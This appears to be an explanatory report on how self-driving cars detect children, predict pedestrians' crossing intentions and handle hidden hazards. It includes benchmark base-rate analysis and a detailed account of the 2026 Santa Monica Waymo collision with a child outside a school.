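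Higher speeds and poor light remain difficult for automatic emergency braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a standard for these systems whose crossing tests use both adult and child dummies, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the standard's main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which 2025 models struggled at higher speeds and in poor light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Good test-track results also carry over only partly to the road. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) found that the systems' real-world performance with pedestrians and cyclists fell well short of their expected potential.

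### Why children are harder to detect

Brandão suggested several reasons for the gap. Children are small, so they fill fewer pixels. They are scarce in training images, partly because many are in school when people take the pictures. They also run, play and bend down to pick things up, so their outlines vary more than adults' do.

The evidence for size is the strongest, though it is indirect. Li and colleagues compared the boxes around children with the boxes that the detectors missed, and found that no box in either group was more than 400 pixels tall or 200 wide. So children are small in the image and detectors tend to miss small people, but this doesn't show that size accounts for the whole gap. A direct test would pair each child with an adult whose box is equally tall in pixels, usually someone standing farther away. If detectors then missed both equally often, size would explain the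 gap.

Both comparisons left out the people who appeared smallest in the images. Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, but a car often needs to detect a child who is still too far away to appear that tall. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of thermal images, states that a car doing 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian from at least 50 metres away. At 50 metres, a child one metre tall is 16.5 pixels high on one of the dataset's two thermal sensors and 23.3 on the other. Ordinary cameras can have much finer resolution, but they also run short of pixels at long range.

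To measure how much the scarcity of children in training data contributes to misses, engineers could train the same detector twice, adding more children to one training set and keeping everything else fixed. Only 3 per cent of the people Li and colleagues labelled were children, so many more could be added, although Brandão warns of privacy problems and of legal limits on photographing children in some countries. Rarity doesn't always predict misses, however. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that it didn't for people with straight elbows.

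Their results on legs also count against part of the posture explanation, since they suggest that a running child, with knees bent and legs apart, should be easier to detect. Crouching and sitting may still make a child harder to detect. Testers could check by photographing child and adult dummies in matching poses, at distances that make them equally tall in the image.

Children are probably harder to detect mainly because they are smaller, but nobody seems to have run the matched comparison that would confirm it. The remedy depends on the cause. More pictures of children would help a lot if too few appear in the training data, but would help rather little if children take up too few pixels in the image. That problem requires sharper cameras or a second sensor such as lidar.

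### Where childhood ends

Once the detector has found a person, the system may have to decide whether that person is a child, and sometimes no fact settles the question. The law can draw a line at 18, but people don't look different on their eighteenth birthday than they did the day before. A girl of six is a child and by thirty she clearly isn't, but no single day in between makes the difference. Philosophers call such a term vague because it has clear cases at both ends, borderline cases in between and no sharp boundary.

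People who label images still have to decide who counts as a child, and they use different criteria. Brandão counted everyone between birth and puberty as a child. The two annotators who worked for Li and colleagues judged by physical appearance, and their agreement was between 0.83 and 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but two annotators can agree because they share the same mistaken idea of what a twelve-year-old looks like, and street photographs don't include people's ages to check the labels against.

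Software has more trouble telling whether an image shows a child. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,000 captioned images and tests three tools for this task. The best tool found 75.3 per cent of the images that showed a child. The dataset includes drawings and partly visible bodies, which makes it harder than most street scenes in some respects.

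Estimating age in years avoids the yes-or-no question of whether someone is a child, but the estimates are rough. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a camera system, piloted at a site in Africa, whose estimates were off by about five years on average on a set of African faces. It could detect infants being carried but got no usable sign of age from their faces or bodies. Brightening the image lowered its estimates by 0.8 to 1.8 years. The paper argues that average error is the wrong measure when a decision depends on a threshold, such as the legal working age, because what matters is how often the system puts someone on the wrong side.

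A driving system can escape part of this problem, because it doesn't have to decide who is a child before it decides how fast to go. Suppose it puts the probability that a figure is a child at *p*. Slowing for someone who turns out to be an adult has a cost *c*. Failing to slow for a child has an average cost *C*, which takes into account both how rarely a child runs out and how bad the result would be. Slowing is the better choice when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or in other words when

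*p* > *c* / (*c* + *C*).

If *C* is 50 times *c*, the car should slow whenever *p* is above about 2 per cent. It should therefore slow even for a figure who is 90 per cent likely to be an adult, but a classifier that outputs only the most likely label would return "adult" and discard the probabilities the planner needs.

The harm from a mistaken slowdown depends on how the car slows. Easing off early delays the trip by a second or two, but braking hard for nothing can cause a rear-end crash. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, mentions 18 complaints that certain trucks had braked automatically without an obstacle, in some cases stopping completely in their lane. A car can therefore act on weak evidence that someone is a child if it responds early and gently.

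Some misclassifications don't affect what a system does. In Aly and ElAarag's design, a traffic signal gives people three more seconds to cross if its camera detects a child, an elderly person or a disabled person in the crosswalk when the time is about to run out. The extension is the same for all three groups, so mistaking a child for an elderly person doesn't change the signal's timing.

### What the label should imply

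A traffic signal that detects a child needs to allow more time for crossing. Research on how children behave in traffic suggests several other implications for an approaching car.

Young children are poor judges of gaps between cars. They learn to estimate distance between about six and nine, but learn to estimate the speed of an approaching vehicle only at around ten to twelve. Ten-year-olds still tend to judge by a car's distance rather than its speed. A car 50 metres away arrives in 5.6 seconds at 20 mph but in 2.8 seconds at 40 mph. A child who needs three seconds to cross the lane and looks only at the distance will treat the two cars alike, though only the slower one leaves enough time. Children also leave themselves more time to spare as they get older, with the margin increasing from ages seven and eight to nine and ten, and again at eleven to thirteen. Adults leave the most. A driver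 therefore has less reason for confidence when a child looks straight at the car than when an adult does.

Children also start running with little warning. Both IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, use a child running out from behind parked cars as a standard test. Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian* includes it among situations that could be fatal if the car did not intervene. Older children bring different risks. CChIPS's *Estimated Injury Risk for Child, Teen, and Adult Pedestrians Struck by Vehicles*, a project at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, notes that teenagers are more likely to walk while distracted or cross before checking for traffic.

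A seven-year-old is about 1.2 metres tall, shorter than an ordinary parked car, so the car can completely hide the child where an adult's head and shoulders would show. A driving system that detects no one behind a row of parked cars can therefore be less sure that no child is there than that no adult is, as a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 showed. Small children can also be hidden from view right in front of a stationary vehicle. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) notes that the US braking standard applies only above 6.2 mph, so it won't prevent most crashes in which a driver pulls forward into a child sitting or standing at the bumper. A driverless taxi that has just dropped off a family needs some way to check that no child is in front of it before it moves.

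A child hit by a car is likely to have different injuries from an adult, because a shorter person's head strikes a different part of the car's front. The US regulator, NHTSA, adopted separate adult and child headforms, artificial heads that testers fire at the car, for its pedestrian crash ratings (*New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection*, 2024). The Philadelphia project is also studying which braking patterns would least injure children, teenagers and young adults.

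Most of these implications concern what a car does before an emergency, such as how fast it approaches, how much room it leaves and how much it relies on a pedestrian's glance. In the last second, the right response is usually to brake hard, whoever is in front of the car.

### Whether a car needs the category at all

That last point suggests an argument that a car can do without the category. It runs as follows:

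1. The extra care that a child calls for is care about what the child may do, above all run into the road.
2. Adults sometimes run into the road too.
3. A car that is ready for any pedestrian to run out will therefore be safe near children, whether or not it recognises them as children.
4. Classifiers make mistakes, and a car that is cautious only when it detects a "child" will be careless whenever it takes one for an adult.

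The category would then not improve safety, and relying on it would give the car another way to fail. The braking tests lend this some support, because IIHS awards points for how much the car slows down. A car with a single class for all pedestrians, or one that brakes for any solid object, could therefore get full marks in the child test.

The trouble lies in what it would take to be ready for anyone. Suppose a pedestrian stands some distance to the side of the car's path and could set off at any moment, reaching the path after *T* seconds. If the car is close enough, its front will already have gone by. Otherwise it has to stop short, which takes *vr* + *v*²/2*a* metres at speed *v*, with reaction time *r* and braking *a*. The car is safe whenever the pedestrian sets off only if this distance is no greater than *vT*, so its speed can't exceed 2*a*(*T* − *r*). With a reaction time of 0.3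 seconds and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the limits are:

| Distance from the car's path | Top speed if the pedestrian may run (3 m/s) | Top speed if the pedestrian will at most walk (1.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 mph | 13 mph |
| 2 metres | 11 mph | 35 mph |
| 3 metres | 22 mph | 58 mph |

The calculation is crude, because it leaves out steering and counts slow and fast collisions as equally bad, but it shows how much depends on the assumption about running. On a busy shopping street, somebody is nearly always within a metre or two of the traffic, and a car that expected all of them to run would hardly move. Human drivers keep going because they think most adults are very unlikely to run out, and they slow down for people they are less sure about. To make progress, a car has to tell these two groups apart somehow.

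Someone who thinks the category "child" is unnecessary can reply that the car could do this using size, motion and place. Lidar measures height directly, tracking reveals a skipping or weaving gait, and the map shows the school. A figure 1.2 metres tall, bouncing on the spot outside a primary school at 8:40 a.m., calls for a lower speed whatever its label. A planner can also use height and gait as continuous measures, without a cutoff between child and adult.

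This seems right as far as the label goes. Whether it also does away with the concept is more doubtful. Height alone would make the car slow for short adults and wheelchair users, and it would give the same answer for a boy on his own as for a boy whose mother is holding his hand. To do better, the system has to combine height with gait, company and setting, and to do so in places it has not seen before, like the Saturday fair. If it manages that, it passes the behavioural test for "child" even though no part of it has that name. (Whether a child's life should also count for more is a separate matter, which no measurement of height can settle.)

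Leaving out the label also makes the system harder to check, because a tester can only swap a child for an adult and watch how the car drives. The most useful pair would be a tall eleven-year-old and a short adult of the same height, because many children that age are still learning to judge the speed of a car. A car that slows for both loses a second or two whenever it passes a short adult, while a car that slows for neither drives as though the child could judge a gap as well as an adult.

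## Intention: predicting whether a person will cross

A car could pass a crowded pavement at a reasonable speed if it could predict which people were about to step into the road. Human drivers routinely guess this from how people stand and move and from what they seem to be doing. Researchers call the machine version "pedestrian intention prediction", but most systems with that name predict movements and do not represent what anyone wants.

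### A woman at the kerb

Suppose a woman waiting for a friend is standing at the kerb, facing the road and glancing at the traffic. A motion forecast is an estimate of where she will be over the next few seconds, and a good one would show her staying where she is. A crossing prediction is about whether she will start to cross within a set time, and here the correct prediction is that she won't. Her intention is what she is trying to do, which is to meet her friend.

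A man next to her, in the same posture, is waiting for a gap in the traffic. He too will stay put as long as the car keeps its speed, so both people get the same forecast and the same crossing prediction. If the car slows down, he will probably cross and she won't. Someone who knows his intention can work out what he would do in situations that haven't arisen yet, including some the car could cause.

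Intentions can also change, and people can hide or signal them. The woman may start crossing at once if her friend appears on the opposite pavement. Until then she might stare at her phone and give no clue, or wave the car on.

Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, define intention as a state of mind that may lead to action under certain conditions. Someone who wants to reach a shop across the road has the same intention whether she uses the traffic signal or waits for a gap in traffic. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that nearly all papers on either "intention prediction" or "action prediction" predict the action. Below, "crossing intention" has this benchmark meaning of whether a person will start to cross within a set time, and "purpose" means intention in the ordinary sense.

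### The standard task

Most of the research uses two collections of video filmed from cars, JAAD and PIE. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD, which has 346 short clips from North America and Europe. PIE (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) is larger, with six hours of driving in Toronto, all in clear weather.

Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, set the rules that most later papers follow. A model predicts whether a pedestrian will cross from 16 frames of video, just over half a second. For each frame it receives the pedestrian's bounding box, usually the car's speed, and often a cropped image or the positions of the pedestrian's joints. The clip ends one to two seconds before an "event", which is the moment the pedestrian starts to cross or, if they don't cross, the last frame in which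 they are visible.

At 25 mph a car covers 11 metres in one second and 22 metres in two. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and firm braking, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so one second of warning is slightly too little and two seconds is more than enough.

Under these rules, human annotators draw the boxes, so the scores include people whom a detector would have missed. The man waiting for a gap also counts as "not crossing" if he steps out after the car has passed, even though he wanted to cross all along.

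Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, describe one of the best recent models, which has three branches. The sequence branch uses the boxes and car speeds from the clip to forecast both for the next two seconds, and another network in that branch then processes the past and forecast values together. The image branch draws the past and forecast boxes on four frames and passes them through networks that can detect which way the person is facing and what is nearby.

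The graph branch reduces each of those four frames to a small diagram. A segmentation network labels the pixels as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. The model then records the distance and angle from the pedestrian to seven points: the two other pedestrians who look largest, the two vehicles that look largest, the nearest part of the road, the nearest part of the pavement, and the centre of the road area. The final layers combine the branches into a score for crossing and a score for not crossing.

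The crossing prediction therefore rests partly on a motion forecast. The training labels record only who crossed, and no part of the model is designed to represent a pedestrian's purpose. The woman's friend would appear as a patch of pixels in the four frames and, if she were one of the two largest other pedestrians, as a point in the graph. Removing the graph branch lowers the model's scores by only about 0.01.

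### Scores and base rates

TrajFusionNet+ has an accuracy of 0.93 on PIE and 0.89 on the full version of JAAD. How good these scores are depends on the accuracy a model could get by always giving the same answer.

Recent models compare least favourably with a constant answer of "yes" on JAAD's behavioural subset, which consists of people near the road whose behaviour annotators described in detail. Li and Müller (2025), in *ACIT*, report that it has 495 crossing and 191 non-crossing pedestrians, but Kotseruba and colleagues describe the 191 as "about to cross", so the labels are a little uncertain. If a share *p* of people cross, always answering yes has an accuracy of *p*, a precision of *p* and a recall of 1. Its F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is then 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With these counts, always answering yes would be right 72 per cent of the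 time and have an F1 of 0.84, and no recent model would beat it by much on accuracy or at all on F1.

But the benchmark does not use exactly those people. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, count 402 crossers among the 648 people in the benchmark, or 62 per cent. The breakdown of test clips by Kotseruba and colleagues suggests that the share is about 64 per cent in the part used to score models. The figures to beat are therefore an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.64 and an F1 of 0.77 to 0.78.

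The table compares four models with these baselines. ACIT is Li and Müller's model. MFT comes from *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025), and ADAPT comes from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset and model | Share crossing | Accuracy of best constant answer | Model's accuracy | F1 of always "yes" | Model's F1 | Model's AUC |
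|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD behavioural, ACIT | 62–64% | 0.62–0.64 | 0.70 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| JAAD behavioural, MFT | 62–64% | 0.62–0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| JAAD behavioural, ADAPT | about 70% | about 0.70 | 0.74 | about 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Full JAAD, TrajFusionNet+ | about 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| PIE, TrajFusionNet+ | about 28% | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

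ADAPT has its own baseline because its accuracy, precision and recall can all be correct only if about 70 per cent of its test clips were crossings. It is unclear why this share differs from the others, since ADAPT used the same division of videos.

Recent models do learn something, since their accuracy on the behavioural subset is 4 to 12 points higher than that of always answering yes, though their F1 scores are barely higher. They also improve on the model that Kotseruba and colleagues proposed with the benchmark, which had an accuracy of 0.58 on this subset, worse than always answering yes.

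AUC is a fairer measure. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen crosser higher than a randomly chosen non-crosser. A model that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, whatever the proportion of crossers. ACIT's AUC of 0.62 means that it ranks 38 per cent of such pairs the wrong way round, and MFT and ADAPT get 30 per cent wrong. MFT does no better even with annotators' labels for each person's gaze, nods and gestures, which a real car would have to detect. With boxes alone, its AUC is 0.48, which is about chance.

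The full version of JAAD adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and don't cross. A model that always predicted "won't cross" would be right about 80 per cent of the time on this set, so an accuracy near 0.9 is about 10 percentage points better than that. AUC corrects for the larger number of non-crossers, but it still rises because they are easy to recognise. Kotseruba and colleagues found that most of the improvement on the full set came from these extra people, many of whom were far from the road and walking parallel to the traffic. But the share of crossers whom all of their leading models got wrong rose from 3 to 10 per cent. The models do worst on people close to the road, for whom a car most needs a correct prediction.

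### What the car's speed gives away

The people in PIE vary more than those in JAAD in appearance, behaviour and position relative to the kerb, and models still get high scores on PIE by any measure. But one input, the speed of the car carrying the camera, makes the task easier than it looks.

In Rasouli and Kotseruba's breakdown of PIE test clips by car speed, the pedestrian went on to cross in 792 of the 1,002 clips where the car was stationary, and in 25 of the 692 where it was moving faster than 30 km/h. Their counts imply that a rule which ignores the pedestrian and predicts crossing whenever the car is stationary would have an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.70. The four published models they tested on those clips, predicting up to three seconds ahead, had accuracies between 0.83 and 0.89 and F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.79.

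The rule probably works because a human was driving. Drivers stop at red lights and for people who look as if they want to cross, so the car's speed reflects the driver's judgement of the scene. A driverless car's speed reflects its own earlier decisions instead, and a prediction that someone will cross is of little use if it arrives only after the car has stopped for them.

The models were weakest at higher speeds, where early warning matters most. PedFormer, the best of the four on this task, had an average precision of 0.95 when the car was stationary and 0.16 when it was moving faster than 30 km/h. Part of that drop is another base-rate effect, since random guessing would score about 0.79 and 0.04. Even so, 0.16 means most of its alarms at higher speeds would be false.

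### New streets

A model that has learned how people behave at kerbs should also work on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Gesnouin and colleagues tested eleven models this way, using the datasets PIE and JAAD. They left out the car's speed because JAAD doesn't record it as a number. All eleven models did worse when moved between the datasets, and some did worse than random guessing weighted by how common each class was. General-purpose video networks did about as well as models designed for pedestrians, which suggests that much of the specialised models' lead came from overfitting to the peculiarities of one dataset.

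In a gentler test, Landry and Akhloufi trained each model on both datasets together, again without speed. The AUC of TrajFusionNet+ fell from 0.91 to 0.84 on PIE and from 0.86 to 0.78 on full JAAD. Removing speed alone lowers the AUC on PIE to 0.86, which accounts for most of the fall there, but it accounts for almost none of the fall on JAAD. One older model had an accuracy of 0.83 on full JAAD when trained on that dataset alone. When trained on both, it predicted that every person in full JAAD would cross, and its accuracy there fell to 0.20.

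These datasets are small. TrajFusionNet+ learned to classify crossings on PIE from 4,770 sequences. Companies with large fleets have far more examples, and their systems may generalise much better, but the companies do not publish scores on these tests.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model has learned from text that people wait at bus stops, meet friends and chase dogs, so it might supply knowledge that small datasets lack. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on video from a virtual-reality experiment in which people walked near automated shuttles. Each model had to predict from two seconds of video whether the person would cross or yield in the next second.

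Without extra training, the models had accuracies of 0.57 to 0.63, while always choosing the more common answer scored 0.57. Asking one of them to reason step by step made it less accurate and raised its response time from a third of a second to between two and four seconds. In one example, the model judged that a shuttle was moving when it had stopped for the pedestrian. After training on the task, two models reached 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for a smaller network without a language model.

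So the prior knowledge seems to help, but only once a model has learned to apply it to traffic. The result applies only loosely to cars, because the camera was on the pedestrian's head and showed what the person saw rather than the person. The general-purpose models were also fairly small, with two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may need less help. Other groups have tested large commercial models on similar questions, or used them to label training examples for smaller ones.

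The study's labels were based on how fast each person walked in the final second, so even here a model could get a perfect score by predicting movement.

### Postures or purposes

PIE does contain labels that come closer to recording a pedestrian's purpose. Human viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and each label is the average of their answers. Viewers thought that 1,285 of 1,834 people wanted to cross, but only about 500 crossed in front of the car. The rest may have waited, crossed somewhere else or changed their minds, and some viewers were no doubt wrong.

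Rasouli and Kotseruba retrained their four models to predict these judgements, sorted into "wants to cross", "doesn't" and "unsure". The models' accuracies ranged from 0.70 to 0.76, while always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 0.75. Averaged over the three classes, the models got 41 to 45 per cent right, where guessing would get 33. They also changed their answers about the same person from one moment to the next, although people rarely change their intentions several times in two seconds. When the researchers counted a model as correct about a person only if all its answers agreed, PedFormer's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

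People standing still were the hardest to predict. Rasouli and Kotseruba suggest that models would need to use context such as a nearby transit stop or a conversation. The benchmark's original model had also made a wrong prediction about a pedestrian who was talking to someone. This kind of context would help predict whether the woman waiting for her friend will cross.

One response is to build purposes into the design. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a network that treats intent as the cause of actions and uses predicted future actions to help detect present intent. The paper reports better results on both JAAD and PIE. But an output named "intent" may still depend entirely on posture, and higher scores on the same clips can't rule that out.

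A better test would keep the woman's posture and movements fixed and change her purpose. An experimenter could simulate two versions of the scene at the kerb. In one, her friend is walking towards her along the same pavement. In the other, the friend is beckoning from across the road. A model that relies only on her posture must give both versions the same score, so its AUC on many such pairs would be exactly 0.5. A model sensitive to her purpose should rate her as more likely to cross in the second version. The experimenter could then keep her purpose fixed, have her lean on a lamp post or turn her head, and check that the score hardly changes.

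The experiment should also vary the car's behaviour. If the car slows down, the predicted chance of crossing should rise sharply for the man who wants a gap and very little for the woman. Virtual reality would suit this experiment because the experimenter could give each participant an errand, and so know their purpose without relying on a viewer's guess. JAAD and PIE don't allow such comparisons because they show each person in only one version of events.

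A model could learn a beckoning friend as just another visible cue, as it learned bent knees. Human drivers can't see purposes directly either. The test therefore needs reasons for crossing that were absent from the training data, such as a hat blowing into the road or an ice-cream van pulling up on the far side. It also needs decoys, such as a stranger beckoning to somebody else. A model that predicted correctly in both kinds of case would have something that functions as a representation of the pedestrian's purpose.

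Emergency braking may need only a good model of postures, because in the last second before someone steps out, their body usually shows that they will. Understanding the person's purpose matters earlier, when the car is still far enough away to slow gently. The boy outside the school may stand still until his friends across the road call him, and by the time his posture changes he may already be running.

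## Hazards inferred before they are seen: the child behind the parked car

In a standard driving-lesson example, a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars, and the learner should brake because a child, not yet in sight, may be running after it. A driver who expects the child stays slow after the ball has gone. An automated car that treats the ball only as an obstacle would also brake, but it would speed up once the ball had left its lane, which is about when the child would arrive.

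The ball is a precursor, a visible cue to a hazard that cannot yet be seen. Another person's behaviour can be one too. In late 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat called KitKat that had been under it for several seconds. A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to lure the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

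Contextual risk is danger that a driver can infer from the setting before any specific threat appears. For example, when cars queue outside a primary school at drop-off time, a driver can expect some doors to open soon and children to get out. A driverless car hit a child in this setting in January 2026.

### Santa Monica, 2026: a girl behind an SUV

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left and drove north along 24th Street. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed.

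Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane, to the left of the Waymo car. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went round the front of the vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911.

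The road was dry and the light was good. The impact happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet after the car had left an adjacent 15 mph school zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue for the stop sign. Either way, a driver had reason to expect children to come out from between the vehicles.

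The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A Reuters story of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions this investigation but reports no finding.

### Where the clock starts

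Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the crash as evidence of how well its system works. According to the company, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the modelled impact.

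The model is probably NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how it works. Waymo's researchers used data on human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. They fitted a line relating the drivers' response times, measured from the start of the surprising event, to how gradually the event unfolded. The modelled driver responds sooner when the event is more abrupt.

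This is a demanding test of reactions, because no real driver watches the road all the time and Waymo uses shorter response times for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the modelled driver prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when responding to a conflict that someone else had started. Waymo also counts a collision with a child as serious if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian, because the lower part of the car is more likely to hit a child. This lower threshold affects how Waymo grades a collision, but it doesn't require the car to approach a school more slowly.

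In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects that a model of this kind measures the response only once the child is visible. It takes the approach speed as given, so it can't show whether the car should already have slowed down. Koopman would compare the car with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to the risks apparent in a situation. Waymo stressed that the girl appeared "suddenly", but Koopman doubts that anyone could appear from behind an SUV in any other way, and he considers a child emerging there a normal event at school dropoff.

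In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. This supports his general point that safe driving takes more than quick reactions, but it doesn't show how fast a careful driver would have passed this queue.

The car's speed of 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, doesn't show that it slowed for the school, because it had only just turned at the junction and may still have been speeding up. A car accelerating gently from rest, at 1 metre per second squared, reaches 17 mph after about 29 metres, roughly the length of a five-vehicle queue. Waymo has not said that the car slowed because of the school, and Koopman sees no reason to give the company credit for something it hasn't claimed. Its silence is only weak evidence, since a company under two federal investigations may have legal reasons to say little. Missy Cummings,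 a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video to give more context, including what the girl was doing before she emerged from behind the SUV.

### How much slower would have been enough

The two impact speeds allow a rough estimate of how slowly each driver would have had to approach. A car that brakes from speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d* has a remaining speed *u*, given by

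*u*² = *v*² − 2*ad*.

For the Waymo car, 2*ad* is 17² − 6², or 253 mph². A car that began braking at √253, or 15.9 mph, would stop in the same distance. The modelled human reacts later and has less distance to brake, so 2*ad* is 17² − 14², or 93 mph², and the highest approach speed that avoids contact is √93, or 9.6 mph.

These figures assume the same deceleration and braking distance at every approach speed. In practice, a slower car travels less far before its brakes come on, which leaves more distance for braking. To allow for this, suppose that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and that both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared. The girl must then have become visible when the car was about 5.9 metres from the point of impact, and the modelled human's reaction time must be about 0.6 seconds. Both limits rise, the human's by much more:

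| | Impact speed when approaching at 17 mph | Highest approach speed without contact, braking distance fixed | Highest approach speed without contact, reaction distance shrinking with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 6 mph | 15.9 mph | 16.2 mph |
| Modelled attentive human | 14 mph | 9.6 mph | 13.0 mph |

Both calculations also treat the girl as stationary at the point of impact. She was moving fast and had almost cleared the car, so if it had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her even without stopping completely. The true limits are therefore probably a little higher.

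The Waymo car would have stopped in time if it had been going only 1 or 2 mph slower, for example at 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier. This helps Koopman's case, because the extra caution would have had almost no downside. But Waymo can point out that the modelled human, approaching at 15 mph, would still have hit the child at about 10 mph. On the second set of assumptions, the car's quicker reaction has the same effect as approaching about 3 mph slower. To do better than the car, a human driver would have had to slow down considerably more. Many careful drivers may pass a school queue at 13 mph or less, but neither Waymo nor Koopman offers data on how many do.

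An investigator could use Waymo's records to test whether its cars take the setting into account, by comparing their speeds on this stretch of 24th Street at 8:30 on school days and on Saturdays, when traffic queues were similar. NHTSA has asked how often each car has passed through a school zone, how the cars identify such zones, and how they detect and classify "children and groups of children". In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank.

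A company can also deal with contextual risk by keeping its cars away from it. Koopman told Axios that a careful driver might have chosen another route. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo not to offer rides at drop-off and pick-up times, mainly because its cars have passed stopped school buses. In Santa Monica, the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, so keeping away would have meant refusing the trip. According to Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car was within the conditions set for its automated driving system.

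### Stopping for whoever might be there

A simple rule would settle the approach speed in advance: never go too fast to stop for whatever might emerge from a blind spot. Let *d* be the distance to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter the car's path. The stopping distance is again *vr* + *v*²/2*a*, with reaction time *r* and deceleration *a*. Keeping it within *d* gives a top speed of

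*v* = √(*a*²*r*² + 2*ad*) − *ar*.

With the same reaction time and braking as before, the limit is 33 mph when the blind spot is 20 metres ahead, 22 mph at 10 metres and 15 mph at 5 metres. At shorter distances, the limit depends on how long the person would need to reach the car's path. It is then the same as for a pedestrian standing beside the road, which we calculated earlier as 1 mph for a child who might run out from one metre away.

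On an otherwise open street with a single parked van, the rule delays the car by a few seconds. On a street lined with parked cars, there is always another gap ahead, so the car would have to crawl the whole way, which would make most residential streets in a city almost unusable.

The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) reduces this loss of speed without giving up the guarantee. It keeps a set of all the positions and speeds that a hidden road user could have. At each step it computes where that road user could have moved and removes the possibilities that the sensors now rule out. For example, if the sensors have just shown that a space is empty, anyone who enters it from behind a truck can't have got far. The planner then compares plans that branch according to what the sensors may detect next. The car makes good progress in the branch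 where nobody emerges, but every acceptable plan must also leave a safe response in case somebody does. Because these plans account for the better view the car will have a few metres further on, the car can go faster than it could if the plan treated the area as hidden throughout.

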